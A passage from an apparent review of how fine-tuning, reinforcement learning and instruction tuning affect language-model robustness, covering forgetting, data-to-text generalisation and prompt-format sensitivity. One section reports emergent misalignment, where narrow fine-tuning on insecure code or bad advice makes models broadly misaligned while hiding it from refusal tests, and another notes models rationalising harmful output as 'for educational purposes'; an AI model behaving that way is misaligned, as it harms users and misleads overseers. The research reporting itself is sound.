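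The order of the stages matters. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the model together, the model scored below 1% on trivia questions, about the same as without a soft prompt. Putting a worked example before each training input didn't help either, although it did in Yang and colleagues' experiments on writing tasks. This is probably because an RTE example also ends in "True" or "False", so it gives the model no practice with any other format.

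Translation training caused a similar loss. After ordinary fine-tuning on English to French, the model's score for English to German, with four examples in the prompt, fell from 8.8 BLEU to 0.2, presumably because it kept writing French. With the two-stage method, the score rose to 15.6, so the model had learned something about translation that was useful in both languages. But the two-stage model's XSum summaries were worse than those of the ordinarily fine-tuned model, so the soft prompt evidently did not absorb everything specific to translation.

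All these scores are low by current standards. Even the original mT5 was poor at most of the tasks and could barely translate, so it had little ability to lose. The experiment shows convincingly that learning one task need not destroy others, but it doesn't show how much a stronger model would lose.

### Doing the wrong task

When a fine-tuned model answers "True" to a trivia question, it may have lost the knowledge it needs, or it may still have the knowledge and be carrying out its training task on an input that calls for something else. To see how the latter could happen, we can treat the model's output as a mixture over the tasks *T* that a prompt *x* might be asking for:

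$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_T P(T\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,T)$$

Suppose that, given a certain prompt, the original model is 20 times as likely to write a summary as to judge sentiment. Fine-tuning on sentiment might multiply the odds of the sentiment task by 1,000. The model would then be 50 times as likely to judge sentiment as to write a summary, so it would summarise only about 2% of the time, even though its ability to summarise, *P*(*y* | *x*, *T*), hasn't changed.

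If this is right, a different prompt should bring the old ability back, and Yang and colleagues have some evidence that it can. Their models fine-tuned on label tasks scored almost zero when asked to write summaries or questions, because they mostly wrote labels. The prompts for every task began with "###", which may have made each new task look like the training task. When the researchers switched to prompts without a shared beginning, the model fine-tuned on sentiment started summarising again, so its ability to summarise had survived at least in part. The change did not restore its ability to write questions, but another prompt might have.

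*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test of whether a model is still doing its training task. The researchers fine-tuned two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. During training the moves were always called "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the researchers changed the instructions so that 1 meant up, 2 meant down and so on, both models scored 0%.

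Next they kept the new instructions but accepted the old words as answers. Success jumped to 93% for one model and 90% for the other, close to their scores on the original game. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they ignored the part of the prompt that had never varied in training. Early in training, their answers mostly followed the new instructions, but this ability then declined rapidly.

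The models ignored instructions in this test, but the test does not show that their older abilities were intact, because the skill they kept was the one they had just learned. One of the two models was an exception in a card game where the instructions changed the value of the jack, queen and king. Its success rate was 23% under the new rule and only 1% when the researchers scored its answers by the old one, so it was not simply using the old values.

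Most experiments can't separate format specialisation from performing the wrong task because the two overlap so much. The answer "True", for example, may be in the wrong format for the intended task but the right format for a different one. The distinction matters to users because a better prompt may help a model that is only doing the wrong task, whereas distorted features would need more training to repair.

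### Does reinforcement learning cause less damage?

The experiments described so far use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model by maximum likelihood to reproduce reference outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The minimum risk training that reduced hallucinations in the medical translator is closely related, since it also uses the network's own output.

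*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which reads text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. Each task had a text version and an image version. The table gives success rates under the changed rules, measured per step for navigation.

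| Task | Starting model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse in all four cases, and reinforcement learning made it better. When the score fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, the model was most likely still answering with compass points, because guessing among the few permitted directions would have scored far more than 1.3%. Lin and colleagues' models similarly kept writing "up" and "down". Chu and colleagues still ran a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, because the model needed it to produce answers in a stable format.

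Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether a model keeps its old skills when it is trained on a new task. They trained a small chat model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. With reinforcement learning, the old abilities hardly changed. With supervised fine-tuning, they declined as the model got better at the new task, most sharply when that task was mathematics.

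Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict the forgetting from how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from those of the original. They measure this distance by the KL divergence, averaged over the new task's inputs:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

Here π₀ is the original model and π the fine-tuned one. Suppose the original gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and that A and B are both correct. One fine-tuned model lowers C to 0.02 and keeps A three times as probable as B, which puts it at a distance of 0.30 from the original. A second was trained on references where the answer is always B, so it gives B a probability of 0.96 and the others 0.02 each, and its distance is 2.19. Both models are right 98% of the time, but the second has moved about seven times as far from the original.

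Reinforcement learning tends to keep the model closer to its original behavior because it can only strengthen answers that the model already produces. Reference outputs are written without regard to what the model would have produced, so training it to imitate them can move it much further.

The distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment with a small image network, and 71% in the language models. These correlations don't establish a cause, but Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the distance directly. For the toy task, they calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning itself. The data a model learns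 from therefore seems to matter more than whether the developer uses supervised training or reinforcement learning.

To explain why training with examples in the prompt helps, Yang and colleagues point out that it changed the weights less than ordinary fine-tuning did, 20% less for summaries and 7% less for questions. This is weak evidence, because a model can forget little after a large change in its weights or a lot after a small one. In the toy experiment, the total change in the weights explained only 34% of the variation in forgetting.

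Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old abilities. They also have no results for the largest models.

### Is the training method or the data to blame?

Several replies to Chu and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning looks bad because researchers gave it poor data or stopped it too early. Lin and colleagues repeated the card game and found the same collapse when the instructions changed. They then varied the instructions during training. In Sokoban, each training example used four random words for the moves and defined them in the prompt. The table shows the Qwen model's success rates.

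| Training | Original words | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, fixed instructions | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised, varied instructions | 91% | 92% | 89% | 84% |
| Supervised, varied instructions and written reasoning | 100% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 76% | 69% | 55% |

Varying the instructions is enough to remove the failure, and supervised fine-tuning then beats reinforcement learning on every variant. This is not a simple win, because the best supervised result depends on written reasoning from a model that Lin and colleagues had already trained by reinforcement learning on the same game. They also chose each model's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, which inflates every method's scores. Still, varied instructions worked well even without written reasoning, so the fixed prompt must have caused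 most of the original collapse.

Ren and colleagues blame the loss of other skills on training that is too short. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model without instruction tuning, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics but worse at following instructions, as earlier researchers had reported. After eight passes, its instruction-following score was 68.9%, up from 64.2% before fine-tuning, and its programming score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%. Broad losses occurred only when 16 passes were combined with a high learning rate that never decreased.

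The quality of the solutions also mattered. When the same model learned from NuminaMath, a dataset with poorer solutions, its programming score fell to 20.4% and its instruction-following score to 52.8%. Smaller models gained little from good solutions and sometimes got worse, apparently because they copied the length of the reasoning without learning how to reason. Even the successful training made the model more likely to produce harmful content. Some models' reasoning included justifications for producing it, such as that the request was "for educational purposes".

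Ren and colleagues' results don't show that longer training cures forgetting in general. They mainly concern gaining new abilities, because the pretrained models had not yet had instruction tuning. A finished chat model has more to lose. The training outputs also contain long passages of reasoning with checks and corrections, which a model can reuse in programming or science. One-word answers don't offer anything comparable, and one-sentence descriptions of restaurants probably don't either.

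Another possible reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning usually gets far more training material. The model may write many answers to each question during training, while a supervised dataset often contains just one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared the methods on Qwen models with equal numbers of answers. Supervised training generalised much better when it used as many correct answers as reinforcement learning, and it matched reinforcement learning when it used as many answers as reinforcement learning generated in total. It did better than reinforcement learning when the answers came from a careful mixture of sources. For models that process images as well as text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for the cause in the data and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the training examples.

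These replies are a persuasive case against the slogan that supervised training memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. Supervised training can generalise well when the data are plentiful, varied and correct. But the replies don't contradict the finding that supervised fine-tuning on an ordinary narrow dataset does harm. Nearly all the better recipes also depend on tasks such as mathematics and puzzles, where a program can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. No program can reliably tell a good summary or weather report from a bad one. Developers of text generators usually have a few thousand human-written references in one format, which is close to the worst case in all of these experiments.

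### Changes in unrelated behaviour

Narrow fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects unrelated to the training data, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers found in 2025 that fine-tuning on insecure computer code could make a model give broadly misaligned answers to open questions about power, harm and society. Others got the same effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. The affected models may still refuse openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals could miss the change. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect is much stronger on some questions than on others. Trying different learning schedules on one narrow dataset produced no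 strong case of a model that learned the data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. Fine-tuning also shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways for the training prompts and the unrelated test questions, which may be how training on one subject affects behavior on others. The datasets that produced the effect consist of bad code or bad advice, so there is no reason to expect the same from fine-tuning on accurate weather reports.

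## Are instruction-tuned chat models more robust, and what makes them so?

Instruction tuning is a kind of fine-tuning, so it could make a model as narrow as training on restaurant descriptions does. But its data cover many tasks and formats, which might teach the model to handle new ones. Researchers can test this by giving the same unfamiliar inputs to a chat model and a generator fine-tuned on one task, then comparing their outputs.

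### Describing data

ChatGPT scored far lower than the other models in an early comparison. *Evaluating Generative Models for Graph-to-Text Generation* (Yuan and Färber, 2023) tested ChatGPT and a version of GPT-3 on the WebNLG test set with the prompt "Generate text from graph:". ChatGPT scored 11.1 BLEU and GPT-3 scored 20.4, while a T5 model that other researchers had fine-tuned on WebNLG scored 59.7. One input contained only the facts that Abner W. Sibal fought in World War II and that Joseph Stalin was a commander in that war. ChatGPT wrote more than 200 words, adding that Sibal led troops with determination and that Stalin recognised his part in the victory. GPT-3 wrongly described Sibal as one of the battles.

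These errors are serious, but they aren't the kind of collapse Reiter described, because ChatGPT still wrote fluent English about the right person without any training on this task's format. The prompt included no instruction to keep the text short or use only the facts given, whereas T5 had learned to do both from thousands of examples. Such long outputs also get lower BLEU scores.

The organisers of GEM ran a fairer test in 2024, a competition for which they supplied no training data. They took half of the inputs from WebNLG and half from Wikidata, a public database of facts (Mille, Sedoc and colleagues, 2024, *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation and Summarization*). The new Wikidata inputs describe people, and none of their 74 relations occurs in WebNLG, although 17 have a direct equivalent in the database behind WebNLG. The table gives human ratings of the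 English texts on a scale from 1 to 7 (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025, *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*).

| System | How it writes | Nothing omitted, WebNLG | Nothing omitted, new data | Nothing added, WebNLG | Nothing added, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | Prompted models, with WebNLG examples | 5.75 | 6.03 | 5.50 | 5.81 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on WebNLG | 5.48 | 5.69 | 5.48 | 5.72 |
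| DCU-NLG-PBN | Mistral 7B Instruct, fine-tuned | 5.44 | 5.42 | 5.38 | 5.24 |
| OSU CompLing | Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on GPT-4's texts | 4.77 | 4.69 | 4.64 | 4.49 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | Rules, then a small fine-tuned T5 | 4.59 | 4.34 | 4.50 | 4.12 |
| RDFpyrealb | Rules only | 5.72 | 5.42 | 5.47 | 5.00 |

The prompted system had the highest ratings on the new data. Its developers, Jobanputra and Demberg (2025), report that it ranked first on all four of the competition's criteria, which also included grammar and fluency. On the WebNLG half, a system that prompted GPT-4 to write the final text scored higher on three of the four criteria, but its developers did not enter it for the other half.

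More surprisingly, the ratings of the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models fell by at most 0.15 points on the new data, and DipInfo-UniTo's rose. The rule-based system's rating fell more than any of theirs. The end-to-end networks, by contrast, collapsed on WebNLG's unseen subjects, so prompting can't be the only protection. The new inputs all describe people, and they may have been easier, since two systems improved on them. Still, a large pretrained model seems to keep much of its robustness after fine-tuning on a task like this one.

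Results for summarisation are similar. Human evaluators preferred the prompted model's summaries in Goyal and colleagues' comparison, and the model lost less of its score on new datasets in DeLucia and Dredze's tests.

### Facts the model can't have memorised

A chat model might write well about a person only because it has read about that person before. To test this, the GEM organisers made two altered versions of every input. In the counterfactual version, they swapped names and values with others of the same type, so that Lady Gaga might get Barack Obama's year of birth. In the fictional version, they replaced them with invented ones, such as the name Wonyer Lator and the birth year 4397.

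Memory mattered little. SaarLST's average rating was 5.99 on real facts, and its overall average implies about 5.84 on altered ones. The same calculation gives a drop of 0.05 for the rule-based system, which has no memorized facts to rely on. The fine-tuned Llama 2 dropped further, from 4.99 to about 4.60.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, repeated the test with nine open models from 2025 and 2026. The facts came from Czech and Slovak Wikipedia articles on local subjects, and the models described them in four languages. Kimi K3, a large language model, rated how faithful each text was to its input on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.49 for true facts, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for counterfactual ones.

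Even this small drop may come from the judge, Kimi K3. Its scores were higher than those of human raters by 0.35 points on true facts but by only 0.16 on counterfactual ones. That difference is several times as large as the drop. A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, put the drop at 0.18, but its scores matched human ratings less closely. The models also didn't always recognize false inputs. The best one correctly classified inputs as true, fictional or counterfactual 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. For many inputs, the models had probably memorized nothing that the data could contradict.

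When the input did conflict with what a model had learned in training, the output sometimes followed the training. Llama 4 Scout dated the Battle of White Mountain to 1620, its real year, although the input gave 2013. It also rejected 1848 as the year of a singer's album because he had not been born yet. Telling the models to treat every fact as authoritative changed the average score by only 0.01, though there were few errors left to fix.

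### Small edits to the input

Typing errors and missing full stops had lowered the scores of fine-tuned mT5 models, and larger models are not immune to such changes. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, edited test examples in up to 17 ways, including spelling, passive voice, negation and dialect. People checked whether each edit changed the right answer. The researchers then counted how often a model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right:

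$$U=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|m_i-o_i|$$

Here *o*ᵢ is 1 if the model gets the original example right and 0 otherwise, and *m*ᵢ is defined the same way for the edited example. Suppose edits to 100 examples make a model fail eight it had solved and solve four it had failed. Its accuracy falls by only 4 points, but *U* is 12.

One study compared three small models fine-tuned for each task (BERT, GPT-2 and T5) with five large ones that received only instructions. When the task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, the small models had an average *U* of 12 to 13 (lower is better), and the large ones ranged from 7.7 for GPT-5 to 12.7 for GPT-4o. When the task was to find and classify names, the small models scored 7.4 to 8.6. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 did slightly better (6.4 to 7.5), but the reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 did worse (9.3 and 13.0).

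The large models were slightly more stable on average, but not on every task. Otmakhova and colleagues compared the two groups only on classification, where the small models picked labels through an added output layer, without generating any text. A model fine-tuned to generate text can fail in many more ways.

They tested the large models on writing tasks with checkable instructions, such as using two bullet points. The average *U* ranged from 8.3 for Claude 3.5 to 12.3 for DeepSeek R1. Adding polite or emotive words, as in "please be so nice as to repeat", produced a *U* of about 7. Some of this could be chance, because a model that samples its output may follow an instruction on one attempt and break it on the next. But chance can't easily explain the *U* of 23 for negation, which often changed what the model had to do. The models seem to have given too little weight to a small word that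 reversed part of the request.

### What pretraining contributes

Chat models are larger than the old fine-tuned generators and are trained on far more text and on many tasks. The effect of pretraining is the easiest of these differences to see, because researchers can fine-tune a pretrained model on the same narrow dataset they use to train another network from scratch. In *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks*, Kale and Rastogi (2020) fine-tuned four sizes of T5 on WebNLG. The first two rows of the table repeat the results of Castro Ferreira and colleagues for comparison.

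| Model | Parameters | BLEU, seen subjects | BLEU, unseen subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end Transformer, no pretraining | n/a | 50.8 | 5.9 |
| Pipeline Transformer, no pretraining | n/a | 56.4 | 38.9 |
| T5-Small | 60 million | 62.6 | 38.8 |
| T5-Base | 220 million | 64.7 | 49.4 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 63.9 | 52.8 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 62.8 | 52.0 |

On unseen subjects, T5-Small equalled the pipeline and T5-Large beat it by 14 points, but going to 3 billion parameters added nothing more. The pipeline had hand-written rules for copying names and T5 did not, so a better comparison for T5-Small is the end-to-end Transformer, which also turns the triples directly into text. T5-Small beat that model by 33 points. The two differ in vocabulary and other details as well as in pretraining, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but a gap this large suggests that pretraining helped,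 not just size.

The benefit is even larger in human ratings. Three people judged whether each text conveyed the same information as the references. On unseen subjects, the accuracy of DualEnc, the best earlier system, fell from 89% to 66%, but T5-Large's fell only from 92% to 90%. T5-Large's BLEU score dropped 11 points on the same subjects, which greatly exaggerates the damage. The largest mT5 lost a quarter of its BLEU score on new WebNLG data, but its accuracy may have fallen just as little.

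T5's developers had also trained it on translation, summarisation, classification and question answering, so its advantage could have come from training on these tasks. Kale and Rastogi tried versions of T5 trained only on raw text and saw no difference in performance. They mention these initial experiments only in a footnote and give no figures. Still, the experiments separate two kinds of training that most comparisons combine, and they suggest that raw text was enough to produce the advantage.

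Pretraining doesn't make a fine-tuned generator flexible. After fine-tuning on WebNLG, T5-Large can describe an unfamiliar astronaut, but that training doesn't teach it to write a longer text or a weather forecast on request.

### Size and the absence of a task dataset

A prompted chat model also has the advantage of not being fine-tuned on a single dataset for the task. Kasner and Dušek (2022), in *Neural Pipeline for Zero-Shot Data-to-Text Generation*, argue that such fine-tuning makes a model overfit to how the data are written and repeat the noise in the references. Their system instead uses templates to turn each fact into a simple sentence, then orders and merges the sentences with networks trained on Wikipedia text. They report that it matched older trained systems on automatic fluency scores but was not as good as the best trained systems.

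If chat models were robust mainly because they had not been fine-tuned on a particular dataset, fine-tuning one on a data-to-text dataset should make it worse on other data. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) tested this in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* with three sizes of Qwen3, an open model from 2025. They prompted each model before and after fine-tuning it on about 40,000 WebNLG pairs. The test inputs came from five other sources, and GPT-5.1 counted the errors in each text. Its rankings of the systems agreed closely with those of human annotators. The table gives the average number of errors per text.

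| Model | Wikidata facts | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, prompted | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, fine-tuned | 0.37 | 1.49 | 16.66 | 2.16 | 2.61 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 0.27 | 0.59 | 3.37 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.17 | 0.16 | 5.21 | 1.36 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B, prompted | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
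| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.53 |

The smallest model did much as Reiter would have expected. After fine-tuning on WebNLG, it improved only on the Wikidata facts, which most resemble WebNLG, and made almost three times as many errors on the weather. But the largest model improved on four of the five sources, including the weather. The lack of fine-tuning on a dataset therefore can't explain why large models in general are robust. Small models seem to be more robust without it, while a large one can learn something from WebNLG that also helps it with other data.

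Two features of the experiment made fine-tuning less harmful than it might have been. Song and colleagues rewrote the WebNLG inputs in the three formats used in the test data, so the fine-tuned models were tested on new subjects and tasks but in familiar formats. They also trained only a small set of added weights and left the original weights unchanged. The error counts aren't adjusted for text length, and a model can avoid errors by writing less. A separate check of how much content the texts covered included only one of the large models, so it doesn't show whether the fine-tuned 32B model wrote less than the prompted one.

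When trained on the E2E restaurant data instead of WebNLG, the 32B model also had competitive error counts on some of the simpler sources, but its texts covered substantially less of the input. The model may have learned to leave out facts, as the E2E crowdworkers tended to do, or it may just have learned to write as briefly as people do about restaurants.

Larger prompted models also made fewer errors, down from 6.1 to 2.5 per weather report, though the 8B model did slightly better than the 32B on the Wikidata facts and ice hockey. GPT-4.1 still averaged three errors for every four weather reports, though newer models may well do better. Earlier models did much worse. Song and colleagues cite a 2024 study of the same five sources, in which 76% to 86% of the texts by open 7-billion-parameter models contained at least one error.

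Model size seems to matter most when a request is unlike most of the model's training text. In Kochelka and colleagues' experiment, the small models averaged 4.70 for faithfulness in English and the large ones averaged 4.97. In Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers, the small models averaged 1.43 and the large ones 4.85. The groups contain models from different developers, so they differ in training data as well as size.

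Otmakhova and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, testing three sizes of Llama 3.1 on mathematical word problems. The average *U* fell from 10.8 with 8 billion parameters to 4.2 with 70 billion, then rose slightly to 5.5 with 405 billion. For negation, *U* was 22, 17 and 18 at the same three sizes. Greater size made the model much less sensitive to spelling but not much better at handling changes in a problem's meaning.

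### Training on many tasks and instructions

Instruction tuning presumably explains why a chat model will write four sentences when asked for four, because it trains the model to treat the prompt as a description of the task. Neither pretraining nor size explains this. Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiment is good evidence that variety in the training instructions matters, although it comes from one small game.

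Varied training can make up for a large difference in model size. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, note that Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned T5 with 3 billion parameters, outperforms the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on some benchmarks. They asked whether such models really follow instructions or depend on phrasings they saw in training.

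One study had 36 graduate students write 319 new instructions for multiple-choice and classification tasks. It then compared the models' accuracy on these with their accuracy on instructions from each model's own training collection.

| Model | Familiar instructions | New instructions | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 57.3% | 54.2% | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 61.4% | 59.2% | 2.2 |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6% | 49.8% | 2.8 |
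| Alpaca 7B | 44.1% | 38.5% | 5.6 |
| Alpaca 13B | 49.1% | 43.9% | 5.2 |

Every model did worse with the new instructions. The exact sizes of the losses are uncertain, because the paper elsewhere reports a loss of 6.9 points for the largest Flan-T5. Some losses were bigger than the averages, such as Alpaca 7B's drop from 32% to 16% accuracy when choosing among several categories. The gap did not shrink in larger versions of Flan-T5, up to 11 billion parameters.

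On average across seven tasks, the largest Flan-T5 did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. The wrong instruction called for the same kind of output, such as a choice between labels, so it may have prompted the right format while the model inferred the task from the rest of the input. This looks like format specialisation again, except that the training set is a collection of instructions instead of restaurants, so an unusual phrasing is out-of-domain.

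The losses were generally smallest on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. The students' instructions for MMLU were also the most similar to the training ones, judging by the vectors the model computed for them. Besides being unfamiliar, many of the new instructions were specific to one task, whereas the familiar ones were general templates that fit any task of a given type. Some of the new ones may also just have been less clear, though that can't easily explain why an instruction for the wrong task worked better.

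It is unclear how much training on more varied phrasings would help. Flan-T5's training collection contained 103 phrasings for the relevant types of task, Alpaca's had 51 and T0++'s had 28. Yet T0++ lost about as little performance as Flan-T5 and much less than Alpaca. Alpaca also started from a different pretrained model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of variety. These models are also three years old and small by current standards.

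### Tuned models against their own base models

Another way to isolate the effect of instruction tuning is to compare a chat model with its base model, the pretrained version from which it was made. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared such pairs for models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and the base models often scored higher. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 90.8% without examples in the prompt, 32.67 percentage points more than the tuned version. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the gap shrank to about 4 points (95.4% against 91.5%).

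On MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations such as drug dosages, the base model did better than the tuned one in six of eight pairs when there were no examples in the prompt. The largest gap, 33 points for a small Llama, is doubtful because its base model has exactly the same scores as an unrelated base model in six of the seven categories. The gaps for the larger models are smaller. For example, the base version of Kimi K2 scored 76% and the tuned version 70%.

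Munjal and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any one of 20 attempts was correct, which favours models whose answers vary. Their results are therefore not strong evidence that instruction tuning makes models less robust in ordinary use. Suppose a base model has a 30% chance of success on every attempt at every problem. It will solve almost every problem at least once in 20 attempts, since 0.7²⁰ is less than 0.001. A tuned model that always gives the same answer and is right on 70% of problems will score only 70%, but someone who reads a single answer would be much better off with the tuned model.

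The two groups also used different decoding methods. The base models began each attempt with a different first token, which guarantees some variety, and then chose the most probable token at every step. The tuned models sampled at random, so many of their attempts could be alike. It is impossible to tell from these scores how much of the gap comes from tuning rather than decoding, and the paper makes no claim about the cause.

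The scoring program could also change the result. On another mathematics test, the base version of a Qwen model led by 10.8 points with one program and by 0.8 with another, because the programs extracted the answer differently. Still, the study shows that large base models already have much of the ability these tests measure. Instruction tuning may mostly change how easily a prompt brings that ability out.

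This study and the one by Sun and colleagues both measure whether a model gets the right option or number, which depends more on knowledge and reasoning than on writing. A chat model could lose a few points on multiple-choice questions when their wording changes and still write a usable summary. The ratings in the GEM competition are better evidence for a user with a new table of data.

Preference training, in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers, is the hardest cause to isolate. Developers usually add it after instruction tuning, so comparing a finished chat model with its base model measures their combined effect. Sun and colleagues observe that tuning on human feedback tends to improve open-ended answers but lower scores on standard tasks. ChatGPT's essay about Abner Sibal would fit this pattern, since a long, confident answer may please a judge who doesn't check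 it against two short facts. But ChatGPT and the GPT-3 version it was compared with may differ in other ways, so the example can't show that preference training was responsible.

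## How much does output still depend on the wording and layout of the prompt?

Chat models lost a few points when Sun and colleagues gave them instructions phrased in ways they had not seen in training. Since 2023 researchers have reported that even smaller edits, such as changing a colon, a capital letter or the character between two examples, can change scores by a lot. They disagree about how much of this effect comes from the models and how much from the scoring.

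### The measurements of 2023 and 2024

Sclar and colleagues wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent formats for a prompt. It varies the separator after a label such as "Passage", the spacing between fields, the capitalization and the way options are numbered, but keeps the words the same. They applied it to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five worked examples in each prompt. With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. On one task, changing the labels "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61% to 71%.

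The best-known result in "Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" is a 76-point spread in accuracy between prompt formats for Llama-2-13B. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove this sensitivity. When the search covered 320 formats instead of ten, Llama-2-70B had a median spread across tasks of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, and GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2.

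Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so comparing models with a single format is risky. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model led by at least 2 points in a different format. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals, so most of the reversals were not due to chance in a small test set.

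Other studies changed the wording instead of the punctuation. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks. The paraphrases changed the models' ranking as well as their scores, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis that reviews this work. The thesis also cites *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), which found that Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with the worst prompts and 45.48 points more with the best. The 70-billion-parameter model scored higher on average than the 7-billion-parameter one, but its scores varied slightly more across prompts (a standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 13.3).

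### One character between examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 options, including a line break, a comma, a hash sign and a question mark. The table gives the results on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Worst | Best | Spread |
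|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.8% | 3.7 | 33.7% | 52.0% | 18.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.4% | 6.0 | 30.8% | 60.2% | 29.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% | 5.7 | 41.5% | 65.0% | 23.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.1 | 64.2% | 80.2% | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 69.3% | 8.8 | 33.0% | 78.6% | 45.6 |

All five are instruction-tuned chat models, and the only commercial one has the largest spread. The effect depends heavily on the benchmark, so a model's spread on one is a poor guide to its spread on another. Changing the separator moved Qwen's score by 23.5 points on MMLU, but by only 5.1 on CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning questions) and 1.8 on ARC-Challenge (school science questions). Llama 70B's scores on the same three benchmarks moved by 16, 40 and 2.6 points, respectively.

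Much of the spread comes from separators that few people would choose. The obvious choice, a line break, gave Llama 8B its best MMLU score and Llama 70B and Gemma their second best. Qwen was the exception, scoring 52% with a line break and 65% with an exclamation mark.

Su and colleagues claim that changing the separator can put any model in the lead, but their full MMLU results for the three smaller models support a weaker claim. When all three use the same separator, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 separators, Gemma with five and Llama with none. Llama seems to come first only if the other two use a different separator from Llama's.

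### Rewording clinical questions

In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) reworded exam questions from MedMCQA, a medical benchmark. Some edits substituted one term for another, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath", and others rearranged the sentences. In one example, a model correctly diagnosed a 72-year-old smoker with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but chose pulmonary edema after the sentences were rearranged.

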